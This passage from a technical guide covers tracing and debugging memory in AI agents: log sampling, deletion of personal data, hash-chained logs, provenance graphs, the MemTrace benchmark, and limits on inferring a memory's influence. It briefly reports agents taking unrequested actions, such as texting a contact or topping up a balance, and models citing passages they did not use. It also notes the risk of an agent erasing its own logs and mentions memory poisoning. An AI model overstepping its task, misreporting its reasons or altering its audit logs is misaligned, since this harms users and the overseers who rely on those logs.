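Searches that return nothing are easy to count if the span records the number of results. An embedding search returns $k$ records even when none is relevant, so an empty result is more likely to come from a filter, a minimum score or the wrong store identifier than from a lack of relevant memories. To find questions that the store can't answer, a team should look for searches whose best score is unusually low.

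In *This Month in AWS Observability*, AWS (2026) announced alarms that run directly on a log query. A team that logs how many results each memory search returns could set an alarm for when the share of empty searches doubles after a software update. AgentCore's own `RetrieveMemoryRecords` spans wouldn't be enough for this, because they don't include the result count.

To find stale records still in use, the team compares the time of each read with the time of the record's last change. M4, for example, might have been read 40 times this week but not updated for a year. An old record isn't necessarily wrong. M1's advice to do a dry run may stay valid for years, though addresses, prices and job titles need checking sooner. A read after the record was deleted is much stronger evidence of a fault, because it suggests that the search index still holds a copy.

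These figures cover the records that retrieval returned, so M4 in the example has two reads even if context assembly dropped it both times. A team that keeps the per-step inventories can calculate the same figures for records that reached the model. A record that is read often but never appears in the context is worth investigating.

### What sampling, truncation, redaction and expiry remove

**Sampling.** If a team keeps 1% of its traces at random and a memory fault occurs in 20 runs, it can expect 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 traces of the fault. The probability of having at least one is

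$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{20} \approx 18\%$$

so there is an 82% chance that no example survives. The same calculation applies to reads. A record that searches returned in 20 separate runs has an 82% chance of looking as if no one ever used it. It would need about 300 such runs before the chance of appearing in the sample reached 95%. A team shouldn't delete "unused" records on the basis of sampled traces.

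Sampling affects averages much less. With a million searches a day, a 1% sample still contains 10,000 searches. If 2% of all searches return nothing, an estimate of that rate from one day's sample will usually be within about 0.3 percentage points of the true figure.

Some systems wait until a trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it, so they can save every trace with an error or a long delay. Memory faults often produce neither, so the team needs additional rules, such as keeping every trace in which a search returned nothing or a record was dropped during context assembly. These rules don't help if a complaint arrives the next day and the system has already discarded the trace. To guard against this without storing every trace in full, the system can keep the query's fingerprint and the record identifiers for every search, and the full text for only a sample.

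On AWS, the percentage set with the `UpdateIndexingRule` command controls how many traces AWS indexes for searching, so a trace that seems to be missing may still be in the log group.

**Truncation.** The instrumentation, the collector and the platform may each have a size limit. Latitude's examples store the `gen_ai.memory.records` list as a single JSON string, so cutting it off partway leaves invalid JSON, and a program may then fail to read even the first record. In a version history, truncation can look like an edit. If the instrumentation cuts off the second half of M4, the comparison will show that half as deleted. Limiting the length of each record before building the list keeps the JSON valid, and storing the original length makes it possible to tell truncation from an edit.

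Langfuse's *Masking sensitive LLM data* describes functions that a team writes to remove sensitive text before a trace leaves the application. This is safer than redacting on the platform, which has already received the original text by then. But if the function replaces every customer's name with "[name]", two memories about different customers may become identical, and a developer can't tell whether the agent retrieved the wrong person's record. Replacing each name with a consistent code, such as "customer-17", keeps the memories distinct. Identifiers need masking too, because a store called `user/maria.lopez` reveals a name even if the trace contains no memory text.

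**Expiry.** Teams usually delete traces after a set time. Langfuse's *Privacy FAQ* lists retention periods from three days to unlimited, with a nightly purge. A memory record can easily outlast the trace of the conversation that produced it. If the agent saved M4 in March, the deployment failed in October and the team keeps traces for 30 days, the October trace shows that the agent retrieved M4, but the March trace showing where M4 came from is gone. Writes are usually rarer than reads, so a team can often keep write traces for as long as the memory record exists.

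Langfuse's *Data Retention* warns that when a trace expires, any dataset entry linked to it will point to a trace that no longer exists.

### Deleting a memory and its copies

Suppose Maria Lopez asks a company to delete what its agent remembers about her. The company deletes the record from the memory store, so the agent can no longer retrieve it. But the text may still be in the span of every search that returned it, in the input of every model call that included it, and in the conversation where she first mentioned the fact. In the European Union, people can often require a company to erase their personal data, and that right extends beyond the copy that the agent searches.

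A version history stores another copy of a memory's text. Latitude records a deletion as one more change to the record and needs the earlier text to show what changed. Developers can therefore still recover text that the user wanted removed.

Deleting the traces may not remove everything either:

| System | What can remain |
|---|---|
| Langfuse | Test examples that someone copied from a trace, and old file versions in storage that keeps them |
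| LangSmith, self-hosted or with separate file storage | Files without a matching expiry rule |
| LangWatch | Files that a trace refers to, such as images |
| AgentCore | The agent's log group, after the team deletes the agent |

Deleting a trace or an agent can leave related data behind. Langfuse confirms that a dataset item remains after the trace it came from is deleted, because the item holds its own copy. According to LangWatch's *Data retention*, the platform keeps a file until someone deletes the project or removes the file by hand, because several traces can share it. LangChain tells teams that use separate file storage to add an expiry rule for each retention period they set. In Jinno's AgentCore test, the log group containing the prompts remained after the agent was deleted, and removing it took a separate command.

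Finding the right traces is often the hardest part of deleting a person's data. Langfuse's *Managing Personal Data* recommends adding user identifiers to traces so that teams can delete one person's data efficiently. Searching by Maria's user identifier returns her own conversations but misses a colleague's conversation in which the agent retrieved "Maria Lopez approves billing changes" from a shared store. A team can find that trace by searching for the record's identifier, which is another reason to log record identifiers with every memory search.

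According to LangChain, a program can delete up to 1,000 LangSmith traces per request by identifier, or all traces in a workspace whose metadata match a given value. The deletion also removes related feedback and statistics, so counts of past reads may fall. LangChain's *How do I delete traces and runs in LangSmith* says that the platform first marks the traces as pending and usually deletes them within a few hours.

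The simplest protection is to keep memory text out of most traces. If traces contain only random identifiers, deleting a record from the store removes the text its identifier pointed to, but no one can later check what the agent read. A team can keep the identifier, the time of deletion and the reason, so that an investigator at least knows the record existed.

### Detecting changes to the log

A trace is useful as evidence only if no one has changed it since it was recorded. Ordinary spans are unsigned, and a platform that stores them in a normal database has nothing to compare an edited span with. Someone with enough access could change M4 to M2 in a stored search result, and the trace would still look complete. Deleting a trace is even easier, because LangSmith and Langfuse both offer deletion as a normal feature. Latitude's history resembles that of a code repository, but its documentation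 describes only ordering by time, with no check that would reveal an edited version.

The risk is greater when an agent can run commands on the machine that stores its logs, because a badly chosen clean-up command could erase the record of what the agent retrieved. The agent program should therefore be allowed to add spans but not to change or delete them, and the logs should be stored on a different machine.

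A hash chain makes later changes detectable. For each log entry $e_i$, the software computes a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

$H$ is the cryptographic hash function that produces the fingerprint, and $\|$ joins its two inputs. If someone edits entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person who controls the whole log could recompute the chain from that point, so the team has to regularly store the latest fingerprint where that person can't change it. The chain also can't reveal that an entry was false when the agent wrote it, or that the agent never wrote an entry at all.

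A team can instead keep its records in storage that blocks changes. AWS can deliver AgentCore's memory logs to Amazon S3, its file storage service, where the team can lock files for a fixed period. Those logs cover extraction and consolidation but not searches, so the team would have to export its search spans separately.

Both methods conflict with a user's request for deletion. Removing Maria's memory from entry 50 breaks the chain, and no one can delete a single line from a locked file. A team can reduce the conflict by storing each memory's text elsewhere and putting only a keyed fingerprint of it in the protected log. If Maria asks for deletion, the team erases the text and the key. The chain stays intact, and an investigator can still see that the agent retrieved a record at that moment, but can't see the record's text.

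## Linking memory writes, reads and errors across sessions

A trace usually covers one run, but a memory record can last for hundreds of runs. An agent may save a correct fact in March, overwrite it with a wrong one in June and act on the wrong one in October. The October trace will show that the search returned a relevant record and the model used it, so a developer who reads only that trace will find nothing wrong.

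*MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Mem0's open-source memory system. One record noted that a user had a new tennis racket from a sports store downtown. A later update rewrote it to say that the user was working on their game with a new racket. The system still had a record of the racket, but no search could retrieve where the user got it.

### Why a log in time order is not enough

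A developer could read the log back from October to June, but these logs are very long. When Deng and colleagues ran four memory systems on long conversations, every system produced logs of more than a million tokens, and the more advanced systems produced nearly ten million. Most entries have nothing to do with a given failure. Neighbouring entries may be unrelated, and the two that explain the failure may be months apart.

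Lineage replaces this reading with links. To see how, change the deployment example so that M4 is short enough to reach the model but contains the wrong address:

```
March     message A: "The staging database has moved to db2.staging.example."
              extract      M4, version 1: staging is at db2.staging.example

June      message B: "The reporting database has moved to db5.reports.example."
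              update       inputs: message B; M4, version 1
                           M4, version 2: staging is at db5.reports.example

October   request: "Deploy the billing service to staging."
              search       M3, M1, M4 (version 2)
              assemble     context with M3, M1, M4 (version 2)
              call model   deployment command with db5.reports.example
```

In June, the update step incorrectly treated news about the reporting database as news about staging. The developer starts from the failed command and follows the links back to version 2 of M4, then to the June update and its two inputs. The developer finds the mistake by comparing those inputs with the output.

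This works only if each search records which version of M4 it returned and each write records which sources it used. A version history like Latitude's would also lead to the June edit. Lineage adds which sources the edit used and where the edited version was later used.

Once the developer has found the fault, they also need to check the later uses. Other deployments between June and October may have read version 2. The agent may also have written new records based on it, such as an August note that staging deployments need access to the reporting database. Correcting M4 leaves that note in place. *MemLineage* (Ouyang, 2026) proposes giving each new memory, when it is written, a signature and weighted links to the retrieved entries that influenced it. Ouyang designed this to defend against malicious memories, but the links would also help with honest mistakes.

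### The relations in a provenance graph

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works and proposes a common way to draw an agent's run as a graph that shows provenance, the origin and history of a piece of information. Artifact nodes, such as messages, memory records and claims, have content. Operation nodes, such as searches, memory writes and tool calls, have an actor and a duration. An ordinary log entry often combines a tool call with its result. The graph separates them, so a developer can investigate what caused the call separately from whether the result was true.

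Nine relations connect the nodes, in four families:

| Family | Relation | Meaning | In the deployment example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support | One text, taken as true, gives good reason to accept a claim or take a step | M3 supports checking the access token |
| Semantic support | Contradict | Two texts cannot both be true of the same time | In October an administrator writes "Staging is still at db2", which contradicts version 2 of M4 |
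| Semantic support | Invalidate | Later evidence with enough authority makes an item unusable | The administrator's message invalidates version 2 |
| Content derivation | Derive | One text is a transformation of another | Version 1 derives from message A |
| Causal dependence | Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | The user's request triggers the memory search |
| Causal dependence | Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without something | The deployment command depends on version 2 if another address in M4 would have changed it |
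| Procedural dependence | Use | The software passed an artifact to an operation | The June update used message B and version 1 |
| Procedural dependence | Generate | An operation produced an artifact | The June update generated version 2 |
| Procedural dependence | Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Version 2 replaced version 1 |

Each family of relations requires different evidence. Judging support means comparing two texts, and judging derivation means asking whether one text came from the other. Testing causal dependence usually requires a second run with something removed or changed, while establishing procedural dependence requires knowing what the software did. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave out "came after" as a relation because timestamps already record the order of events, and order alone doesn't establish that one step depended on another.

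Mixing up the families leads to false conclusions. For example, version 2 of M4 derives partly from message B, but message B is not evidence for version 2's statement about staging. A supported claim can still be false if the memory behind it is false, because support is tested on the assumption that the source is true. Version 2 therefore supports the claim that staging is at db5 whether or not version 2 is correct.

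### What software can log and what it cannot

Wang and colleagues also classify relations by how a developer can obtain them. Software logs some relations as it runs, and someone has to infer others afterwards. The agent may declare a few, for example by citing a memory in its answer.

| Relation | Can software log it directly? | Other ways to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Use, Generate | Yes | None needed |
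| Update | If the store keeps versions of each record | Match successive records to the same place |
| Trigger | If a fixed rule starts the step, such as a retry after an error | Infer it when the model chose to act |
| Depend-on | No | Rerun the step with something changed, or track the flow of data |
| Derive | No | Compare the texts, or rely on the sources the agent declares |
| Support, Contradict, Invalidate | No | A person or a model judges the texts, or the agent declares the relation |

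Declared relations are the weakest. A model may cite a memory that it didn't use, or act on one that it never mentions.

In the June session, software can log that the update step received message B and version 1 and produced version 2. It can't log that "db5" came from message B, because a model wrote version 2 and could have taken the address from elsewhere in its prompt. The developer can infer the source with some confidence, since few other texts would contain that address, but would be much less confident about the source of a paraphrased preference such as "likes short answers".

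*LMLineage* (2026) attempts this inference sentence by sentence. In one recorded session, the software attributed 72% of a sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model's own knowledge. In another demonstration, an agent summarised its session for long-term memory, and the software traced several sentences in the draft to the system prompt. A developer could safely delete those sentences because the agent receives that prompt on every run. The idea is useful, but the published evidence consists of demonstrations, and a quantitative test was still in progress.

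Logged relations can still narrow a search. Wang and colleagues follow content through the steps that used and generated it, and add a "support-candidate" link wherever that content could have reached a claim. In their worked example, new evidence discredits a memory after the agent has answered, and a candidate link from the memory to the answer marks the answer for checking. Applied to M4, the method would mark every report between June and October that version 2 could have reached. Determining whether version 2 changed any of them requires replay, which later sections cover.

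Wang and colleagues argue convincingly that finer logging would not settle more of these questions, because even a record of every token would provide no evidence of dependence or support. They advise teams with a limited budget to log at the level of steps and put the rest of the budget into making steps rerunnable and setting consistent rules for human judgement.

### How MemTrace records a memory system

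Deng and colleagues at Zhejiang University and Alibaba used a graph to find the causes of real failures. Their graph is simpler than the nine-relation scheme. It has variables, such as messages, memory records, summaries and prompts, and operations, such as model calls, searches and filters. Links connect each operation to its inputs and outputs. The average graph in their study has about 2,260 nodes and 3,610 links.

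The Python package smartcomment was written to build these graphs. Tools like MLflow and Langfuse mainly record events, so a trace may contain an update without linking the old record to the new one. Frameworks such as TensorFlow capture links between values, but only in programs built from the framework's own components. With smartcomment, a developer adds statements to existing code. These statements name an operation, its inputs, its outputs and the links between them.

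A memory system may copy a record or rebuild it from stored text, so the developer supplies a rule for deciding when two objects are the same record. If the system changes a record in place, smartcomment adds a new version to the graph and keeps the old one. A deletion leaves nothing to link to, so Deng and colleagues added two statements to Mem0's code that create a "deleted" marker and link the removed record to it.

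Because the instrumentation is manual, the graph contains only what the developer marked. The developer must also decide how finely to divide the work. EverMemOS, another memory system in the study, searches, asks a model whether the results are sufficient, and may then search again with a new query. If the first search misses a record and the model wrongly judges the results sufficient, the error could be attributed to either step. Deng and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by treating the whole sequence as one operation, so even a correct diagnosis doesn't identify which step within it needs repair.

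### The earliest decisive faulty operation

Several operations may go wrong on the way to one bad answer, so Deng and colleagues define which of them counts as the cause. Let $G$ be the graph of a failed run, and let $Z(G)$ be 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. An operation $o$ is a candidate if it is faulty and every operation upstream of it worked correctly. To test whether it is decisive, imagine replacing its faulty output with the correct one and assume that every operation downstream then works perfectly. Call the resulting graph $G^{(o,*)}$. The operation is decisive if

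$$Z(G^{(o,*)}) = 0$$

With $D(G)$ as the set of operations that pass both tests and $t_o$ as the time of operation $o$, the cause is the earliest of them:

$$o^* = \arg\min_{o \in D(G)} t_o$$

In the changed deployment example, the March extraction was correct and the June update was faulty. If the update had left M4 alone, a perfect search and a perfect model would have used the right address, so the update is the cause. The October model call isn't the cause, because it has a faulty operation upstream.

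Because the definition assumes that downstream steps work perfectly, it would pick the June update even if the October search would have missed M4 with the right address. In that case, repairing the update alone would not have saved the deployment, so a developer may find a second fault after fixing the first. The definition also fails if an answer needs two facts and separate faults destroyed both, since correcting either fault alone would not be enough. For such cases, Deng and colleagues propose looking for the smallest set of faults that would fix the answer if corrected together, but MemTrace doesn't do this yet.

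MemTrace identifies a decisive operation by relying on a model's judgement about what would have happened if that operation had been corrected, without making the correction and rerunning the agent. Testing a correction to a March record would mean rebuilding the store and replaying perhaps hundreds of later interactions for each suspected operation, and a later step might fail anyway.

### Searching the graph

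MemTrace gives a language model tools for moving through the graph in these steps:

1. Combine the question with the correct answer, and search the original messages by keyword and by embedding. Merge the two lists with reciprocal rank fusion and keep the top eight messages.
2. Put those messages and the question on a list with room for 16 items.
3. Take the earliest item and fetch every operation that read or produced it.
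4. Have the model judge each operation. If it worked correctly, add its relevant outputs to the list and return to step 3. If it is the decisive fault, stop.

The search runs for at most 200 rounds. The model can read an operation's outline before opening its full text, which keeps a long prompt from filling the context.

For the failed deployment, the correct answer is "db2.staging.example", so step 1 should find message A. The model checks the extraction, accepts it and adds version 1 of M4 to the list. Version 1 leads to the June update, whose output has the wrong address, and the search stops there.

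MemTrace thus depends on being given the correct answer. Benchmarks include one, but a production team often has only a complaint. Deng and colleagues measured how the choice of starting messages changes without the correct answer. With it, the top eight contained 70.34% of the messages that held the evidence, compared with 59.50% with the question alone and 62.20% with the question and the system's own wrong answer. Judging the operations in step 4 also requires knowing which fact went missing, so the total loss in production may be larger.

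A variant, MemTrace-OBS, discards the links. It turns each operation into a block of text, sorts the blocks by time and lets the model search them for words or patterns.

### Results on MemTraceBench

To test both methods, Deng and colleagues built MemTraceBench, a set of 160 failures with the faulty operation marked in each. The failures come from four memory systems, 40 from each, running on three public datasets of long conversations: LoCoMo, LongMemEval and RealMem. The systems are Mem0, EverMemOS, a plain RAG store and a "long-context" system that keeps the conversation in a 32,000-token window.

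With GPT-5.4 as the investigating model, the methods identified the marked operation in these shares of cases:

| | Reading the log at once | MemTrace-OBS | MemTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-context | 0% | 7.50% | 20.00% |
| RAG | 52.50% | 87.50% | 65.83% |
| Mem0 | 5.00% | 55.00% | 59.17% |
| EverMemOS | 17.50% | 35.00% | 7.50% |
| All systems | 18.75% | 46.25% | 38.13% |
| Tokens per case | 1.17 million | 0.30 million | 1.88 million |
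| Minutes per case | 0.9 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Reading the log all at once did worst, partly because the logs were too long for the model and Deng and colleagues kept only the last 600,000 tokens. That removed many early operations, which explains much of the failure on Mem0 and the long-context system, where faults often arise while the system is building its memory.

Given a search tool, the model tended to search for words from the correct answer and jump straight to the end of the run. This worked well for RAG, which stores messages unchanged, so its errors can only occur late in the run. Following links from the original message worked better for Mem0 and the long-context system. The search-based method uses about a sixth as many tokens, so it is the sensible first choice unless a team suspects a bad write.

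MemTrace-OBS's overall lead is less certain than it appears in the table. The lead is 13 cases out of 160, and sampling error alone gives each overall figure a margin of about eight points. The margins are wider for single systems because each has only 40 cases.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the investigating model. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, MemTrace found 14.17% of the faulty operations and MemTrace-OBS 9.38%, so newer models may well improve on the GPT-5.4 results. MemTrace's accuracy with GPT-5.4 also rose from 44.17% to 58.33% on the three systems other than long-context when the researchers supplied the messages that held the evidence and a short description of the memory system. A team investigating its own agent can always write that description.

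All these percentages measure agreement with human labels, which are uncertain. The five annotators came from the author team. Three of them examined each case independently, and they discussed cases without a majority. Before discussion, pairs of annotators disagreed on 3% to 46% of the cases they shared. The annotation software also offered a preliminary automatic diagnosis as guidance, which may have biased some labels towards the kind of answer an automatic method gives. Outside annotators working without that guidance would provide a stronger test.

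### Repairing a prompt with the diagnosis

Diagnoses can help improve a memory system even if they are often wrong. Deng and colleagues used MemTrace to improve three of Mem0's prompts, for extracting facts, deciding on updates and answering questions. In each of three rounds, they ran Mem0 on a LoCoMo conversation, had MemTrace diagnose the wrong answers, and gave the operation it identified as faulty to another model, which rewrote the prompts involved. On seven held-out conversations, Mem0's score rose from 59.08% to 66.70%.

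Without the diagnosis, the same procedure lowered the score to 44.73%. This comparison somewhat overstates MemTrace's benefit, because the model in the comparison group had to rewrite all three prompts but saw only the final answering step, so it couldn't see the effects of two of them. The rise from 59.08% is the fairer measure, though it comes from one memory system and one dataset. MemTrace also had the evidence messages and the system description in this test, so the gain reflects its more accurate configuration.

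### Telling write, retrieval and reasoning errors apart

Deng and colleagues sort memory failures into five types. A developer can check for them in the order in which information passes through the system:

| Error | What happened to the fact | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | It never entered a memory record | An assistant listed music venues in Portland, but Mem0's extraction step saved none of them |
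| Update | A later change removed or damaged it | The racket record lost the name of the place it came from |
| Deletion | The system deleted the record | None in the benchmark |
| Retrieval | The store had it, but the final context didn't | A search returned an old count of 27 bird species and missed the newer count of 32 |
| Response | The context had it, but the model answered wrongly | The context listed four art events and the model counted one |

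The examples come from a report on Mem0 that GPT-5.4 compiled from MemTrace's diagnoses, and Deng and colleagues warn that some details may be inaccurate. The absence of deletion errors is weak evidence that deletion is safe, because Mem0 is the only one of the four systems that deletes records, and deletions made up about 1% of its write operations.

"Retrieval" here covers everything up to the final context, so the original deployment failure, where context assembly dropped M4, would count as a retrieval error. A record of what the context contained at each step distinguishes such losses from failed searches.

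A developer should check that the fact was available and the expected answer was correct before blaming any stage. While collecting their 160 failures, Deng and colleagues excluded 70 of 230 cases (30%), 67 because the dataset's question or answer was faulty and 3 because the automatic grader was wrong. *MemAudit* (2026), which tests whether a memory system can recover hidden facts about a simulated user, counts a memory failure only if the conversation contained enough evidence. Otherwise, the fault may lie in a task that gave no reason to mention the fact, an assistant that never raised the topic, or a simulated user that gave too little detail.

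Checking each stage separately also seems to work better than asking a model to diagnose the whole trace at once. The first version of *MemDoctor* (2026), a repair method for agents that remember images as well as text, used a single model call to read the entire memory trace of a failed question. Across 215 failures, 74% of the first diagnoses placed the error in the answering step. Excluding yes/no questions, the resulting repairs fixed 32% of the failures, while simply answering again with step-by-step analysis fixed 31%. A version that checked one stage at a time fixed 60%. This agrees with the poor result for one-pass reading on MemTraceBench, and it is based on whether repairs worked rather than on annotators' labels.

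*MemDoctor* also includes a case in which the researchers planted the fault themselves, by removing a number from a record so that it said only that warehouse positioning cuts lead time "by a significant amount". The system gave that phrase as its answer. When the model reviewed its own work, it found no error, because the answer matched the record. A separate check found that the record didn't state how much, traced the fault to the write stage and restored the number from the original conversation. Planting faults gives researchers a correct diagnosis without annotators, although planted faults may be simpler than natural ones.

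*EvalMem* (2026) classified failures across seven memory systems and three datasets, and allowed a failure to have more than one cause. Retrieval was the most common cause in every setting. Deng and colleagues attribute part of their retrieval errors to a limit of ten results per search. But in one of *EvalMem*'s tests, on LoCoMo with GPT-4o mini, accuracy peaked at eight to ten results, so raising the limit may not help. Reorganising the stored memories to make them easier to search improved accuracy. *EvalMem* also found that live interaction exposed failures caused by outdated evidence, which replaying a fixed conversation can miss.

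These studies locate errors mainly in what a system remembers or answers. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that evaluates the complete chain from evidence through memory and tools to the outcome. MemTraceBench, which is not in their catalogue, covers the path from a message to a wrong reply. It contains no case like the failed deployment, in which a bad memory write leads the agent to run a command.

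## Why a logged retrieval does not show influence

Suppose the deployment agent's inventory lists M1, "Do a dry run before every deployment", as present word for word, and the agent's next action is a dry run. Even a complete log would not justify writing in the incident report that the agent did the dry run because of M1.

### What presence establishes

Influence means a difference between two probabilities. For a memory $m$, the rest of the context $c$ and an action $a$,

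$$P(a \mid c, m) \neq P(a \mid c, m')$$

where $m'$ is a different version of the memory, or nothing at all. A trace contains one action sampled from the left-hand side and none from the right. If the model does a dry run 95% of the time with M1 and 95% of the time without it, M1 has no influence on the dry run. If the figures are 95% and 60%, M1 matters a great deal. Both situations can produce exactly the same trace.

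The model works from its input, so a record included there can directly influence the output. Wang and colleagues describe logged use as an over-approximation of dependence. The records passed to a step include every record the step directly depended on, plus an unknown number that made no difference.

An inventory of the memories in an agent's context can list many more than those that mattered. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, a memory system that puts every stored lesson into the agent's first message. In several tests, the system drew up to three lessons from each of 50 past runs, so the model could start a task with as many as 150 lessons in its context. An inventory would list all of them at every step until compaction, without distinguishing the few that mattered.

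### Memories that change nothing

A model may ignore a memory it has retrieved. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the memories of four agent systems and measured how often the agents still succeeded. Success fell on most tasks when the researchers damaged the full records of past runs, but usually changed little when they damaged the short lessons distilled from those runs, even when they replaced a lesson with symbols such as "%$#&". A retrieval log would have listed the lessons every time.

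These results cover only success rates, so an agent may have taken different steps and succeeded just as often. One of the four systems gives the agent only lessons, not full records. Removing those lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, while garbling them had little effect. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of a block of text may have helped. If so, the lessons had an influence compared with having no lessons, but their content had hardly any. A claim of influence therefore has to specify what the memory is compared with.

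A memory may also repeat what the model already knows. On one set of 100 factual questions, an agent gave 62 exact answers with intact memories and 63 to 65 with damaged ones. On a second set, it gave 48 with intact memories and 43 to 47 with damaged ones. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the score always fell on the second set, so a small effect is possible.

When a memory repeats the agent's instructions, removing only one of them can hide the agent's reliance on having either. Suppose the system prompt also requires a dry run, and removing either M1 or that instruction alone changes nothing. Removing both might still change the action, because the agent depended on having one of them. A team that deletes M1 as useless and later removes the instruction for the same reason could lose the dry run.

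Finally, a memory may change the wording without changing the action. With M3 in its context, the model might write "A token expired last time, so I'll check it first" and then request the check. Without M3, it might have requested the same check as a routine precaution. In that case, M3 influenced the message but not the tool call. People reading the trace can easily miss this because the message looks like an explanation of the call.

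### Influence without a nearby retrieval

The opposite mistake is to look for a memory only in the steps just before an action. Suppose M1 enters the context at step 2 and the model writes a plan to check the token, do a dry run, and then deploy. At step 9, compaction keeps the plan and drops M1. The agent does the dry run at step 15, 13 steps after the last search. M1 may still have determined that action through the plan.

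Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) note in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* that an agent may fail at step 15 because of a decision at step 3, and that raw logs often don't make the connection obvious. Their memory system makes causes harder to trace because it extracts tips from past runs, removes task-specific details, and merges overlapping tips. A run from months ago can therefore affect a new task through a merged tip, but the new trace shows only that the tip was retrieved.

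A memory can also influence behavior through changes an agent makes to its environment. If a memory leads an agent to change a setting in a configuration file, another agent without access to the memory store may act on that setting weeks later.

### Similarity between a memory and an action

When an action closely resembles a retrieved memory, the natural conclusion is that the model copied it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, named this pattern experience-following. When a new task resembled the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output too. They tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

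| Agent | Task | Test cases | Records retrieved each time | How they compared outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | Write code that queries hospital records | 2,392 | 4 | A code plagiarism score |
| AgentDriver | Plan a car's path for the next few seconds | 2,000 | 1 | The distance between paths |
| CIC-IoT Agent | Identify attacks in network traffic | 1,200 | 3 | Embedding similarity |

Input similarity and output similarity rose together in all three. This is weak evidence of influence, because similar tasks tend to have similar correct answers. A competent model without memory would also write similar code for two similar queries, and the study has no condition without memory to compare against.

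Xiong and colleagues plotted running averages over the whole sequence of tasks and gave no correlation coefficient, which adds to the doubt. As a memory store fills up, closer matches become available, and two averages that both rise can look strongly correlated even if the correlation across individual tasks is weak. For AgentDriver, their appendix also describes output similarity as a comparison with the correct path rather than the remembered one. If that wording is exact, output similarity there measures accuracy rather than copying from memory.

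A separate test with AgentDriver is more convincing. It kept the same retrieved examples for each task but replaced their stored outputs with correct ones. A performance gap between the original and corrected memories appeared immediately under every rule for what to store. Only the content of the memories had changed, so that content must have influenced the results. Under the strictest rule, performance with the original memories eventually caught up.

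A high retrieval score doesn't reliably predict whether an agent will follow a record. Xiong and colleagues found records that closely matched a new task but whose stored output the agent didn't follow. Deleting records with a poor history of results raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.89% to 42.65% and the CIC-IoT agent's from 63.33% to 67.67%. They attribute the gains to removing records that matched the task but weren't followed.

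A match between a memory and an agent's action is stronger evidence of influence when the action would be unlikely without the memory. A dry run is a common precaution, so one that matches M1 is weak evidence that M1 influenced the agent. But if the deployment command contains an address that only M4 could have supplied, M4 almost certainly influenced the command. Unusual details like this are the best evidence of influence in an ordinary trace, but most advice doesn't contain them.

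### Visible use in a transcript

Sometimes the agent's own messages mention a memory. Lee and colleagues studied such messages systematically. Each WikiTrace lesson links to a summary of the run it came from and to that run's full log, and the agent can open either while it works. In three text-based environments, agents did so 508 times in 430 runs. Three language models then judged what each opened run had contributed:

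| Label | Share | What the judges had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Revise insight | 24% | The agent acts on a correction to a stored lesson |
| Refine insight | 14% | The agent uses a detail that a lesson left open |
| New fact | 4% | The agent uses information about a step that no lesson covers |
| Confirm plan | 32% | The agent explicitly says that the run agrees with its plan or a lesson |
| None | 19% | None of the above |

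The instructions for "confirm plan" include a rule that "matching actions alone do not establish stated agreement". If an agent opened an old run and then did what that run did, the judges couldn't count this as confirmation unless the agent stated its agreement. They also had to discount information that the agent already had from its instructions, its lessons or the current task. This excluded much of the repetition that makes a memory look useful when it isn't. Each label needed a word-for-word quotation, which a program checked against the transcript.

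Even with these rules, the judges often disagreed. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two judges had a kappa of 0.77 on why the agent opened a run but only 0.46 on what the run contributed. With the third judge, kappa for contribution was 0.49, and 46 of the 508 cases had no majority label.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the labels describe what the agent states in its reasoning, not what produced the outcome. An agent can state a revision that it would have made without the retrieved memory, and an influence that leaves no visible sign is labeled "none".

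They also examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. In two examples, the agent failed the test because it took an extra step. In the first, a friend had texted the user to ask for an Amazon order and a payment request. The agent did both and then texted the friend a confirmation, "as per the memory item about responding to contact requests". In the second, the agent had to send $250 through a payment app and topped up the account balance first, but none of its 12 stored rules mentioned top-ups.

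Both agents had memories in their context and did something nobody had asked for, but only the text message has a visible link to a memory. Across all 355 failures, the judge found no link in 171, or 48%. A memory may have influenced the agent in some of those without the agent mentioning it, and others probably happened by chance. When the researchers ran the agent again without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved in most earlier attempts, so one failure with a memory present is weak evidence that the memory caused it.

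### Citations and stated reasoning

A developer can ask the model to cite the memories behind each statement, but the model may cite a memory that supports the statement even though it never used that memory. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes such a citation as correct but not faithful, and gives the example of a model that recalls an answer from its training and then attaches a document that happens to confirm it.

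Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations can be changed. The model answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words of the answer into a passage that the sentence hadn't cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

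Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, the rate is zero by design, because the model always gives the same output for the same input and the researchers chose passages it hadn't cited.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more reliable overall. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

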